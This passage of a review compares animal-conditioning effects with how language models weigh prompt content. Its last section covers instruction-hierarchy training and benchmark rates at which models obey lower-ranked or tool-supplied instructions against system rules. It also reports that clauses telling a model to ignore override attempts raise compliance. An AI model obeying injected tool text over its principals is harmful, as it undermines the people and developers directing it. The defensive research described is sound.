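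Knowledge overshadowing involves two different outcomes and depends on how common each is, whereas overshadowing in conditioning needs only one outcome. A learner that only counts pairings cannot show the conditioning kind, but it can easily make the error about the singer. Suppose the training text links "North Korean leader" with Kim ten times and "North Korean singer" with a singer's name once. For the prompt "North Korean singer", Kim gets ten points from "North Korean", while the singer's name gets one from "North Korean" and one from "singer". The learner therefore answers Kim, by ten points to two.

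With enough training, the delta rule would correct this error. If every strength starts at zero, "North Korean" ends with a strength of 1/3 for Kim, "leader" with 2/3 and "singer" with −1/3. The prediction of Kim is then 1 for the leader and 0 for the singer, however common each statement is. In this simple case, competition for a shared prediction error would prevent knowledge overshadowing rather than cause it. Language models also learn from their errors during training, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why the mistake persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models. The researchers suggest that the representation of a short distinctive part merges with the representation of the longer shared text.

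*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports a related pattern in factual questions. When models answered incorrectly, about 40 to 70 percent of the names they gave were more popular than the correct ones. A wrong name chosen at random from the same pool as the correct one would be more popular about half the time, which weakens this evidence.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "knowledge overshadowing" more broadly, for cases in which part of a prompt dominates the model's attention and leads it to overgeneralize. By that definition, GPT-3's preference for sentiment over punctuation might count, although nobody has shown that sentiment reduced what the model learned about punctuation.

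## Can an earlier instruction or a familiar item hold back later learning?

Kamin's rats had to learn from experience that the noise predicted a shock. An experimenter can tell a person what a cue does, and a developer can do the same for a language model with one sentence in the system message. If that sentence works like earlier training, it could reduce what the model learns from later examples.

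### Blocking by description

Kelly and Ludvig (2025), in *Blocking of associative learning by explicit descriptions*, showed people colored shapes and asked whether the shapes caused a reward. In the first experiment, people learned the value of one shape either from trials, as in Kamin's design, or from a written description. Either way, they later learned less from trials about a second shape that appeared with the first. This is true blocking, because the description replaced Kamin's first phase and the second shape was redundant.

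In the second experiment, one group practiced with single shapes and compounds before reading the description, and the other group had no practice. Blocking was stronger in the group that practiced.

Practice may matter because a description of one shape gives no information about how two shapes combine. Mitchell and Lovibond studied this question with colors that signaled a shock. People showed forward and backward blocking when the instructions suggested that two signals together would bring a double shock, but not when the instructions implied a single shock.

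A Bayesian learner would also show stronger blocking when outcomes add up. Suppose A causes one shock, and A and B together also cause one. If shocks add up, B cannot be a cause, so its probability is 0. In the control, where A is untested, exactly one of the two must be a cause, so B's probability is 1/2. Blocking therefore lowers B's probability by 1/2, three times the 1/6 in the allergy puzzle, where two harmful foods caused the same reaction as one. Kelly and Ludvig's practice trials may have taught people that rewards add up, though practice could also have made the task easier to follow.

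The allergy puzzle could test the same effect in a language model. One prompt would begin with a sentence stating that A causes reactions, the control would begin with the same statement about C, and both would then list the same meals of A with B. The more the sentence about A raises the model's probability that A is a cause, the more it should block learning about B. If it raises that probability from 1/2 to r, the probability that B is a cause is 1/(1 + r) after a reaction to a meal of both foods. This is 2/3 if the sentence has no effect, 0.57 if r is 0.75, and 1/2 if the sentence makes A a certain cause. An experimenter could vary r by attributing the sentence to an allergist in some prompts and presenting it as a neighbor's guess in others. No published study seems to have tried this.

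### When the instruction stops being true

The closest experiment on language models used an instruction that became false. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors. In each round, the model chose to play against Sam or Alex. One opponent, for example Sam, was the better choice for the first 40 rounds, with a 70 percent chance of a win and a 15 percent chance each of a tie and a loss. The odds then switched, and Alex was the better choice for the last 40 rounds.

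Some prompts included a sentence about the player who was easier to beat at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game", and others did not. Each model played both versions, with and without extended written reasoning.

When given the sentence, all four models responded too little to the change in the odds. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted more, and Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt describe Opus 4.5 as flexible. Extended reasoning affected the models differently, but it generally did little to make them more responsive. People who follow a rule also tend to be slow to notice that circumstances have changed, so Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt suggest that this insensitivity is not unique to humans.

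This is not blocking, because the sentence and the later games concern the same cue, Sam. The models may have trusted the instruction more than their own results. The sentence may instead have given them a strong initial belief about Sam, as any equally convincing evidence would have. Or they may update slowly in general, although the games without the sentence partly control for that.

The sentence could also have changed which evidence the models collected. A model that believes Sam is weak has little reason to try Alex in the first 40 rounds, while a model without the sentence probably tries both. If a model always plays Sam, and Sam wins 70 percent of the games and loses 15 percent after the switch, the model can expect 34 wins, 34 losses and 12 ties over all 80 rounds. A model that gives every round equal weight and knows nothing about Alex would not have a strong reason to leave Sam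 based on this record. It would have a much stronger reason if it considered only the last 20 rounds, of which it would win about three.

Some changes to the game would help to separate these explanations.

| Change to the game | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the sentence to someone who is often wrong | The model switches sooner | Trust in the instruction |
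| Replace the sentence with a record of past games that makes Sam equally attractive at the start | The model switches no sooner | A strong prior belief, whatever its source |
| Leave out the sentence, but show results for both players in the first 40 rounds | The model still switches late | Slow updating in general |
| Keep the sentence, but show results for both players after every round | The model switches sooner | Too little evidence about Alex |

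Numerical rewards would make the comparison more precise than wins and losses. *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis, 2025) describes a task in which the player gets a verbal hint and then chooses between options whose rewards vary around unknown averages. With such rewards, an experimenter could estimate how much contrary experience it takes to outweigh a hint.

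Testing blocking requires another cue and a sentence that stays true, so none of these changes would do it. Suppose the model usually beats Sam, who always plays under a green lamp, and usually loses to other players, who sit under a white lamp. One prompt begins with a sentence describing Sam as weak. The control prompt begins with the same sentence about Kim, who never plays. Both prompts then contain the same games, after which the model chooses between two new players, one under each lamp. If it prefers the green lamp less after the sentence about Sam than after the one about Kim, the description has blocked learning about the lamp.

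### Familiar items and old values

Earlier material could also hold back learning through latent inhibition, which is slower learning about a cue that first appeared with no consequence. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens within the prompt of a pretrained language model.

In latent learning, unlike latent inhibition, earlier exposure helps later learning. Edward Tolman used the term for what an animal learns while exploring without a reward. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a similar benefit in Qwen and LLaMA models on mathematics problems and graphical interface tasks. Models that first trained without rewards improved more once rewards began than models rewarded throughout. This training changed the weights, so the result does not show how a familiar item in a prompt affects learning.

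There is much more evidence on proactive interference, in which older memories make newer ones harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories. The value for "visual art", for example, might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat. At the end, the models had to report the latest value for each category. As the number of values per category grew from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Most wrong answers were earlier values for the same category, but with many values per category, models increasingly gave answers that had never appeared in the stream.

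Telling the models to forget the earlier values of a category hardly helped. With 100 values per category, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, and errors clustered just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fabricated exchange in which the assistant answered a question about the earlier values and the user then began a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it did with 30 to 45 without it. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests that a clear boundary between tasks can reduce interference even when an instruction to forget does not.

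Accuracy also depended on how many categories the model had to report. In a version with prompts of fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two categories, but less than 5 percent of its answers were right when it reported all 46. Each category had the same number of old values in both cases, so the old values alone cannot explain the failure.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used the same kind of stream to compare how well 39 models remembered the first and latest values. Average accuracy was about 94 percent for both with three values per category, but with 300 it fell to 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. In comparable experiments with people, new material usually disrupts memory for old material more than the reverse.

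Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model separate overall scores for recalling first and latest values, each out of about 188. Every model scored higher for first values, but the difference varied greatly. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Some scores probably reflect more than memory, since interference cannot explain why one small Llama model recalled none of the first values when each category had three values but 76 percent of them when each had 300.

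### Did the models fail to learn the new value?

Proactive interference would resemble latent inhibition if familiarity with a category made a model less ready to learn its new value. But the model may instead learn the new value and still answer with an old one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this inside the models, using conversations in which a user's preferences about food, music or learning style changed.

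When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old preference, a simple classifier could usually recover the current one from the model's internal activity just before the answer. The classifier gave the current preference an average probability of 85 percent for Qwen and 82 percent for Llama, compared with 3 to 6 percent with shuffled labels. The errors therefore did not come simply from a failure to encode the new preference, but the classifier did somewhat worse on wrong answers than on right ones, so part of the problem could arise earlier.

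Guo and colleagues then made selected parts of the models attend more to the current preference and less to old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of the 467 answers that had given an old value, and it made no correct answer wrong. The result shows that the model could use the current preference once it attended to it. It does not show that the model could have identified that preference alone, because the method needed a separate program to do so.

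The timing of the error also points to selection. In a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key stored for the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93 percent of failures when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came between them.

Old values can together outweigh a new one even when the new one is stored perfectly. Guo and colleagues model a single softmax layer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value's attention score is 3 points higher than the score of every old value, softmax gives it about 20 times the weight of any single old value. The layer then copies the current value 91 percent of the time when there are two old values, 50 percent when there are 20, and 9 percent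 when there are 200.

Models seem to have become much better at simple updates. When one item had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 prompts even after short written reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Models still had difficulty with more complex histories. In logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state. Each answer depended on a chain of earlier moves in the log, so a model could answer wrongly because it missed a move, not because an old value interfered.

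Proactive interference also differs from latent inhibition because the cue in the interference tests already has other answers, which can compete with the new one. In latent inhibition, learning is slow even though the cue has no earlier outcome to compete with the new one.

### What would a test of latent inhibition look like?

The learning rules differ on whether they predict latent inhibition in a language model. Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, a new cue has a strength of 0. If nothing follows it, the prediction error is also 0, so the cue's strength stays at 0 and later learning is no slower. A DeltaNet layer should behave the same way.

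Pearce and Hall's theory predicts latent inhibition because a cue loses associability when its consequences stop being surprising. But Qiao's PH-attention, which borrows from that theory, starts every cue with an associability of zero. A cue that has appeared without consequence therefore has no less associability than a new one, so the layer should show no latent inhibition if the cues have separate features.

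Softmax attention could slow learning without any loss of readiness to learn. The layer stores every pairing of a cue with an outcome in full, but earlier appearances of the cue alone dilute the response. Suppose a layer stores eight appearances of a cue with no outcome and then one pairing, and gives all nine equal weight. Its response is 1/9 of full strength, whereas a new cue would produce a full-strength response after one pairing. After eight pairings, the response is still only half strength. The average is the same if the pairings come first, as they do in extinction, so this slow learning has the same cause as the loss of a response in extinction.

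An experimenter could look for the effect in a language model by mentioning an invented food, B, many times before pairing it with a reaction. But "no consequence" can mean two things in a text. If B appears in shopping lists, the model becomes familiar with the name but gets no evidence about the food's effects. If a patient eats B at eight meals without a reaction, the model also gets evidence that B is harmless.

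After the harmless meals, a sensible learner should be slow to change its mind. Suppose it starts by treating every probability of a reaction to B as equally likely. After eight harmless meals and then eight meals with a reaction, it would estimate the probability at 9/18, or 0.5. Without the harmless meals, it would estimate 0.9. A slow rise in the model's answers would therefore not show that the model had learned to ignore B. Rats that hear a tone many times without a shock get similar evidence, so some of their slowness to learn that the tone predicts a shock may also be sensible.

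The shopping lists give a cleaner comparison. One prompt would list B eight times, and the control would list another food, E, in the same places. Both prompts would then describe the same meals of B, each followed by a reaction and separated by harmless meals of other foods. The experimenter would ask a fresh copy of the model about B after each meal. If the model's answers rose more slowly after the lists containing B, this would be closer to latent inhibition. The answers could also rise faster, because repetition might make an unfamiliar name easier for the model to process.

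Changing the outcome would help show whether the model has learned to ignore B or whether its old answers are interfering with new ones. The patient could first eat B at several meals without getting a rash, then get a headache after later meals of B. If the records of the earlier meals never mentioned headaches, the old answer, "no rash", would not directly compete with "headache". If the model still learned about headaches more slowly for B than for a new food, it might have learned to ignore B altogether, as Mackintosh's theory would predict. It might also have inferred that B is harmless in general, so the first phase should include other foods that cause headaches but no rash.

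A simpler version could use pairs of tokens. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling and colleagues counted the early stage of learning as complete when a model reached at least 97 percent of its best accuracy. An experimenter could compare how many pairings a familiar token and a new one need to reach that point. But in this task, each time the familiar token appears before the pairings begin, another token follows it. Using a different token each time would keep the model from learning one strong rival answer, although many weak ones could still weaken the new association.

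The test should also vary the context, because familiarity does not always slow people's learning. Fixman and colleagues describe experiments by Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy in which people learned faster about a familiar cue when the context was new. Byrom and colleagues proposed that people learn faster when the cue and the context differ in familiarity than when they are equally familiar or equally new. In a prompt, the meals could appear under the same heading as the shopping lists, such as "Household diary", or under a new one, such as "Clinic notes". A new heading could also weaken the model's retrieval of the earlier lists, so the control prompt would need the same change.

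## Do the first or the last items in a prompt count for more?

Every model that Chattaraj and Raj tested recalled the first value of a category better than the latest one. In other studies, late items had the advantage. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers use "recency" for at least three effects. This section compares only items that play the same role in a prompt, such as examples or retrieved passages, because conflicts between developer and user instructions also depend on who wrote each instruction.

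### Three meanings of recency

People who hear a long list of words and then try to repeat it usually remember the words at the beginning and end best. Psychologists call the early advantage primacy and the late one recency. Recency in this sense refers to which items a learner can retrieve.

Recency can also mean that late evidence counts for more in a judgment. A juror could remember every witness equally well and still give the last one the most weight. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn, who showed that people can overweight either the first or the last evidence they receive.

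Finally, a new association can replace an old one, as when a document corrects a customer's account number. Only this case closely resembles a conditioning effect. If a tone stops predicting a shock, or starts predicting food instead, a rat eventually responds according to what it learned later. But replacement involves one cue with two outcomes, so it is not cue competition.

A learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner equation favors late evidence whenever outcomes vary. For a single cue and a learning rate of 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.30 in the cue's strength, the one before it 0.21, and the tenth from the end 0.01. But a language model could give late lines more weight for other reasons, such as attention heads that attend mostly to nearby text.

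Many language models are poor at replacing old associations with new ones. Chattaraj and Raj gave models identical streams and changed only whether they asked for the first or the latest value. A learner that overwrote its old associations could not have reported the first values. Larger models recalled the first values better, and size accounted for about half the variation between models in how well they did so. But size hardly predicted how well models recalled the latest values.

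A model can answer with an outdated value more often when that value appears closer to the question. Guo and colleagues took conversations that mentioned an old preference and labeled it as outdated, then moved that mention closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of answering with an old value rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version.

### Why is the middle of a prompt harder to use?

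Models often retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long prompt better than from the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that this pattern comes partly from the kinds of retrieval that training rewards. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

In one task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. They recalled almost everything and usually began with the first item. In another task, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and they did better on items nearer the end. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models had a U-shaped recall curve, meaning they recalled the first and last items better than the middle ones. The Llama model still recalled nearly the whole list, but it started from either end.

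The late advantage follows from the training, since the second task never required more than the last seven items. The early advantage is harder to explain because the whole-list task rewarded every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it comes partly from reading in one direction. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which process text from left to right, so the first item can influence how they process every later one. To test this, the researchers trained models with two other designs on the whole-list task.

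| Design | How it reads the list | Recall | Where recall starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder (GPT-2, Llama) | Left to right | Nearly perfect throughout | Usually at the first item |
| Recurrent network | Left to right | Best near the beginning | Usually at the first item |
| Encoder-decoder (T5) | In both directions | About equal at all positions | Anywhere, about equally often |

This supports the idea that one-directional processing contributes to the early advantage, although T5 differs from the other models in other ways too. In the decoders, the early advantage also depended on attention sinks, attention heads that put most of their weight on the first token whatever it is. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the early advantage and damaged recall of the whole list, but hardly affected recall of the last few items.

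Attention sinks cannot be the only cause, because models without attention can show the same curve. Instead of using attention, Mamba carries information in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list.

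Mamba's state consists of many channels that fade at different rates. A channel that keeps 99.9 percent of its content at each token still has 90 percent after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 95 percent has less than 1 percent left. Airlangga and colleagues found a small number of channels that fade slowly, many of them in one layer. When they cut these channels off from the first statement, the model recalled it much less well. Cutting off the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

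The latest statements had an advantage because they had had less time to fade. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position in the list, especially for the latest statements. The dip in accuracy in the middle of the list was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

### Passages and answer options

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the one document containing the answer at five different positions among 20. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points across positions for the small Qwen3-1.7B but by only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The older GPT-3.5 had lost more than 20 points in similar tests when the document was in the middle.

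Most models still showed a slight U-shape, but these small differences could be partly noise. The measure subtracts the lowest of five accuracies from the highest, so it is usually above zero even for a model with no position bias. Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering.

The same models favored the first option in multiple-choice questions. The effect was largest in Qwen3-1.7B when it was given five worked examples and answered without written reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B.

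*Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger bias. The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about pictures, supplying ten passages of text with each question and changing only the position of the passage with the answer. One model answered 45.2 percent of questions correctly when that passage came first, 32.3 percent when it was in the middle and 28.6 percent when it came last. Across all three models and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the passage came first than when it came last. Removing the picture did not shrink this gap. In one model family, the gap was 14.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 16.5 at 7 billion and 10.5 at 32 billion.

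This bias may have been so much larger because the wrong passages were chosen differently. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were probably easy to dismiss. Liu and colleagues used passages that a search system had ranked as highly relevant to the question. A model that answers from the first plausible passage would do well in the first test and badly in the second. Consistent with this, the 32-billion-parameter model copied answers from wrong passages at least twice as often when the right one came last. But the models also differed between the studies, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of passage directly.

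When the first passage in the prompt contained the answer, adding another passage with the answer later helped little. A second copy of an answer can't help much if the model has already used the first, so this result need not be blocking, though it resembles it.

### Weighing evidence

For judgments, the clearest late advantage comes from a counting task. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, a sequence of 40 letters in separate messages. The models then chose which of two target letters had appeared more often. To measure how much each position influenced the choice, the researchers fitted this equation:

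preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Each x is 1 if one target letter appeared at that position and −1 if the other did. The weight w measures how strongly the letter at that position moved the final preference, and b is a constant. A model that counts correctly gives all 40 positions the same weight.

Without written reasoning, the models gave by far the most weight to the last letters, very little to the middle ones and slightly more than that to the first. Their answers were about as good as guesses. With written reasoning, they went back over the letters and counted them, and the weights became nearly equal. With practice over ten games with feedback in one conversation, direct answers relied even more on the latest letters, and the models became more confident.

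Judgments can also favor early evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that placed one informative item at different positions among nine neutral ones. In four model versions, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the item changed the model's stated belief more when it came first than when it came later. So written reasoning does not always remove the effect of position.

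*AMEL* (2026) reports no effect of position. Two small models judged code after a 50-turn conversation in which five turns leaned toward "no". The bias was −0.36 when those five came first, −0.39 when they came last and −0.38 when they were spread out. The tasks may explain some of the differences between studies, since counting letters requires combining many weak pieces of evidence, while a single informative item stands out from neutral text. According to the literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the direction of positional bias varies with the model, the prompt length and the task.

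### How much can the bias vary within one model?

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had it choose between them. Fitch tested 13 such pairs of words in ten conditions that changed only how the disagreement was presented. The headers were either neutral, such as "Document A", or presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. The documents had identical or different wording, and some repeated "is" followed by the answer.

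Each pair appeared in four versions, covering both ways of assigning the two words to the two documents and both document orders. Fitch measured the model's preference for "Waterfall" in log odds and compared the two versions where that word came first with the two where it came last. A general preference for "Waterfall" raises all four log odds equally, so it cancels out in the comparison.

The model favored the first document in all ten conditions. The table gives the advantage in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). Fitch's figures are half the difference between coming first and coming last, so the last column is based on twice those figures.

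| Headers | Wording of the documents | Uses of "is [answer]" | Early advantage (nats) | Odds of a word when first, relative to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical | 0 | 0.884 | 5.9 times |
| Official or recent | Identical | 2 | 0.679 | 3.9 times |
| Neutral | Different | 0 | 0.635 | 3.6 times |
| Official or recent | Identical | 0 | 0.569 | 3.1 times |
| Neutral | Identical | 2 | 0.485 | 2.6 times |
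| Official or recent | Different | 0 | 0.482 | 2.6 times |
| Neutral | Different | 1 | 0.377 | 2.1 times |
| Official or recent | Source also described in the text | 0 | 0.265 | 1.7 times |
| Official or recent | Source also described in the text | 2 | 0.205 | 1.5 times |
| Official or recent | Different | 1 | 0.172 | 1.4 times |

With neutral headers and identical documents, removing the repeated phrase increased the advantage from 0.485 to 0.884. This is evidence against the idea that the phrase causes the bias by prompting the model to copy the first answer that followed it. Different wording reduced the advantage, but Fitch notes that those conditions also averaged over more versions of the text, which could have lowered the estimates.

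Fitch also concludes that official headers consistently reduce the bias, but in one comparison, which used identical documents containing the phrase, the advantage rose from 0.485 under neutral headers to 0.679 under official ones. This difference could be due to chance. In the cleanest condition, the description of the source had about four times as much influence as position.

General advice to put important material first or last is unreliable because the best position depends on the model and the task. Rewording a prompt can also change the size of the effect of position about fivefold.

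### Does it help to group similar examples?

The order of a whole set of examples can matter, as well as the position of one item. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) trained small transformers on 12,000 classification tasks so that the models could learn new tasks from context (*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*). Each new task had 32 examples representing lines of different lengths and orientations. In the rule-like version, only one of these features determined the category.

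With their weights frozen, the networks classified 99.1 percent of new items correctly when all examples of one category came before any of the other, and 88.9 percent when the categories were mixed. In another task, networks had to infer the positions of colored animals on a grid from nine examples, where color determined one coordinate and the kind of animal determined the other. They got 100 percent right after grouped examples and 23.3 percent after mixed ones. The difference was smaller for Llama 2, which got 94 percent right on the grid task after grouped examples and 83 percent after mixed ones.

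Russin and colleagues call this a "blocking advantage", but they mean blocked practice, not Kamin's effect. Both orders contain the same examples with the same labels, so each cue is equally redundant in both, whereas a test of Kamin's effect compares prompts with different trials, such as meals of A in one and meals of C in the other. Russin and colleagues' test also measures how well the network learned the rule, not how one cue affected learning about another.

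The advantage of grouping also depends on the networks' earlier training, so it isn't a fixed property of in-context learning. All the tasks in that training had been grouped and rule-like, which made mixed examples unfamiliar. When Russin and colleagues trained other networks on grids in which color and animal jointly determined each coordinate, the advantage appeared on those grids instead. It reversed when untrained networks learned the line categories by changing their weights. These networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training examples with mixed order but only 50 percent with grouped order, because learning the second category erased what they had learned about the first.

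### How can order imitate or hide blocking?

Suppose a model reasons like the Bayesian learner in the allergy puzzle but is biased toward early items. It uses the first half of the list in 90 percent of runs and, independently, the second half in 30 percent. With a prior of 1/2, its average answers for B would be as follows.

| Prompt | Answer if the model always uses the whole list | Answer with the early bias |
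|---|---|---|
| Forward blocking | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Forward control | 0.667 | 0.550 |
| Backward blocking | 0.500 | 0.605 |
| Backward control | 0.667 | 0.650 |

The gap between each blocking prompt and its own control is 0.045 in both orders, but an experimenter who compared only the two blocking prompts would conclude that forward blocking was stronger. The bias also hides most of the blocking, since the gap would be 0.167 without it. An equally strong late bias would swap the forward and backward numbers and leave the gaps unchanged.

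Order can also produce a difference that looks like blocking when there is none. Kamin's comparison group skipped the first phase, but leaving that phase out of a prompt moves the compound meals to the beginning of the list. A model with the same early bias that never uses the meals of A alone would answer 0.55 for B when those meals come first and 0.65 when the prompt leaves them out. The control with food C avoids this problem because it keeps the compound meals in the same position.

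Another option is to mix the two kinds of meal, so that neither is consistently closer to the question. If eight meals of A alone alternate with eight meals of A and B, the Rescorla-Wagner equation with a rate of 0.3 gives B a final strength of 0.12, compared with 0.50 when C replaces A in the meals of A alone. The Bayesian prediction does not change. Mixing therefore preserves most of the expected blocking, but it no longer allows a comparison between forward and backward order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes shuffling examples for a similar reason, after four arrangements led to drastically different accuracy in two older models.

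A test of order effects needs more than one shuffled order. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering 12 examples left the average result unchanged but changed the result for half of the individual prompts by more than a nat. The average can stay the same even when order matters, because shuffling can move helpful examples toward the end as often as away from it. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reordering examples changed performance about as much as replacing them, in tests that included GPT-5.

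Invented foods could make the problem worse. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that models relied 43 percent more on recent examples in tasks where they had little prior knowledge. An experimenter should therefore generate many item orders, use each order for both a blocking prompt and its control, and calculate the difference within each pair before averaging.

Fitch's four-way design also works for the names of the foods, which should swap roles and positions equally often, as in Vogel and colleagues' study. In Fitch's pilot, which lacked this kind of balancing, the model's bias toward certain words produced a false effect of 1.58 nats, about six times the position bias in the cleanest condition.

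## What decides when developer and user instructions conflict?

Suppose a developer's system message tells a chatbot to answer in English, and a user asks for French. The chatbot can't follow both instructions, so researchers can tell from its reply whether it followed the developer or the user. Most research on developer and user instructions is about conflicts like this.

Cue competition arises when two cues predict the same output. Suppose the system message asks for one-sentence answers to billing questions, and every billing question in the conversation so far has carried the tag "#velm". The developer's rule and the tag both predict a short answer, so those answers can't show how much the model has learned about the tag. Testing that requires putting the tag on a question the rule doesn't cover. If the model is less likely to answer briefly than it would have been without the billing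 rule, the rule has blocked learning about the tag.

A conflict test can't replace this one, just as the conflict between sentiment and punctuation could not show overshadowing. Even if a model always sided with the developer, or always with the user, we couldn't tell from that whether it had learned what the tag means.

### How do companies train models to rank instructions?

An instruction hierarchy is a rule, taught in training, for which source a model should follow when instructions conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools.

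"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model on different examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines", and the pieces were placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The model was trained to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. The model should therefore ignore a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should still switch to Spanish when a customer asks.

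OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method that uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the right instruction. The ranking now has four levels. Safety policies in a system message rank highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and tool output. The training conflicts are deliberately simple. For example, a higher-ranked message limits the answer to "Yes" or "No", a lower-ranked one is written to elicit a different answer, and a short program checks the reply.

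This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Its win rate against an older model in chat comparisons, which reflects how much people or graders like the replies, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Training can therefore change which source the model follows, though not equally at every level.

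*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the ranking as an optimization problem. Each instruction gets a weight that depends on its level, and a program picks the set of compatible instructions with the highest total weight. Suppose a system instruction has a weight of 100, a user instruction 10 and tool text 1. The system message asks for JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for an advertisement in plain text. JSON and the advertisement total 110, while plain text and the advertisement total 20, so the model should write the advertisement in JSON.

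Under this rule, an instruction counts just as much when another one already requires the same thing. If the developer and the user both ask for JSON, both instructions stay in the chosen set. A model that followed the rule exactly would settle conflicts, but the rule gives no reason to expect blocking.

### How well do models follow the ranking?

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in *IH-BENCHMARK*. In some conflicts, the user's request went against a rule in the system message, and in others, text returned by a tool went against the user's request. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

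| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models succeeded in 97 to 98 percent of cases on average when nothing conflicted, so most failures were not due to a general inability to do the tasks. The best models in this group almost always followed the ranking, and newer versions of GPT and Claude have since come out. A model can follow the system message and still give way to text from a tool, as Grok 4.20 did.

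The content and wording of a rule also mattered. The models kept to an allowed topic 97.1 percent of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2 percent of the time. When the system message added clauses, such as one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. The rule came from the same source in both versions, so source alone does not determine whether a model complies.

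The distance between the two instructions can matter even more. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma-4-31B a system message that required English and a final user message that asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7 percent of runs when one unrelated exchange separated the messages, and in none when eight did. Yet it almost always detected the conflict when they asked about it directly.

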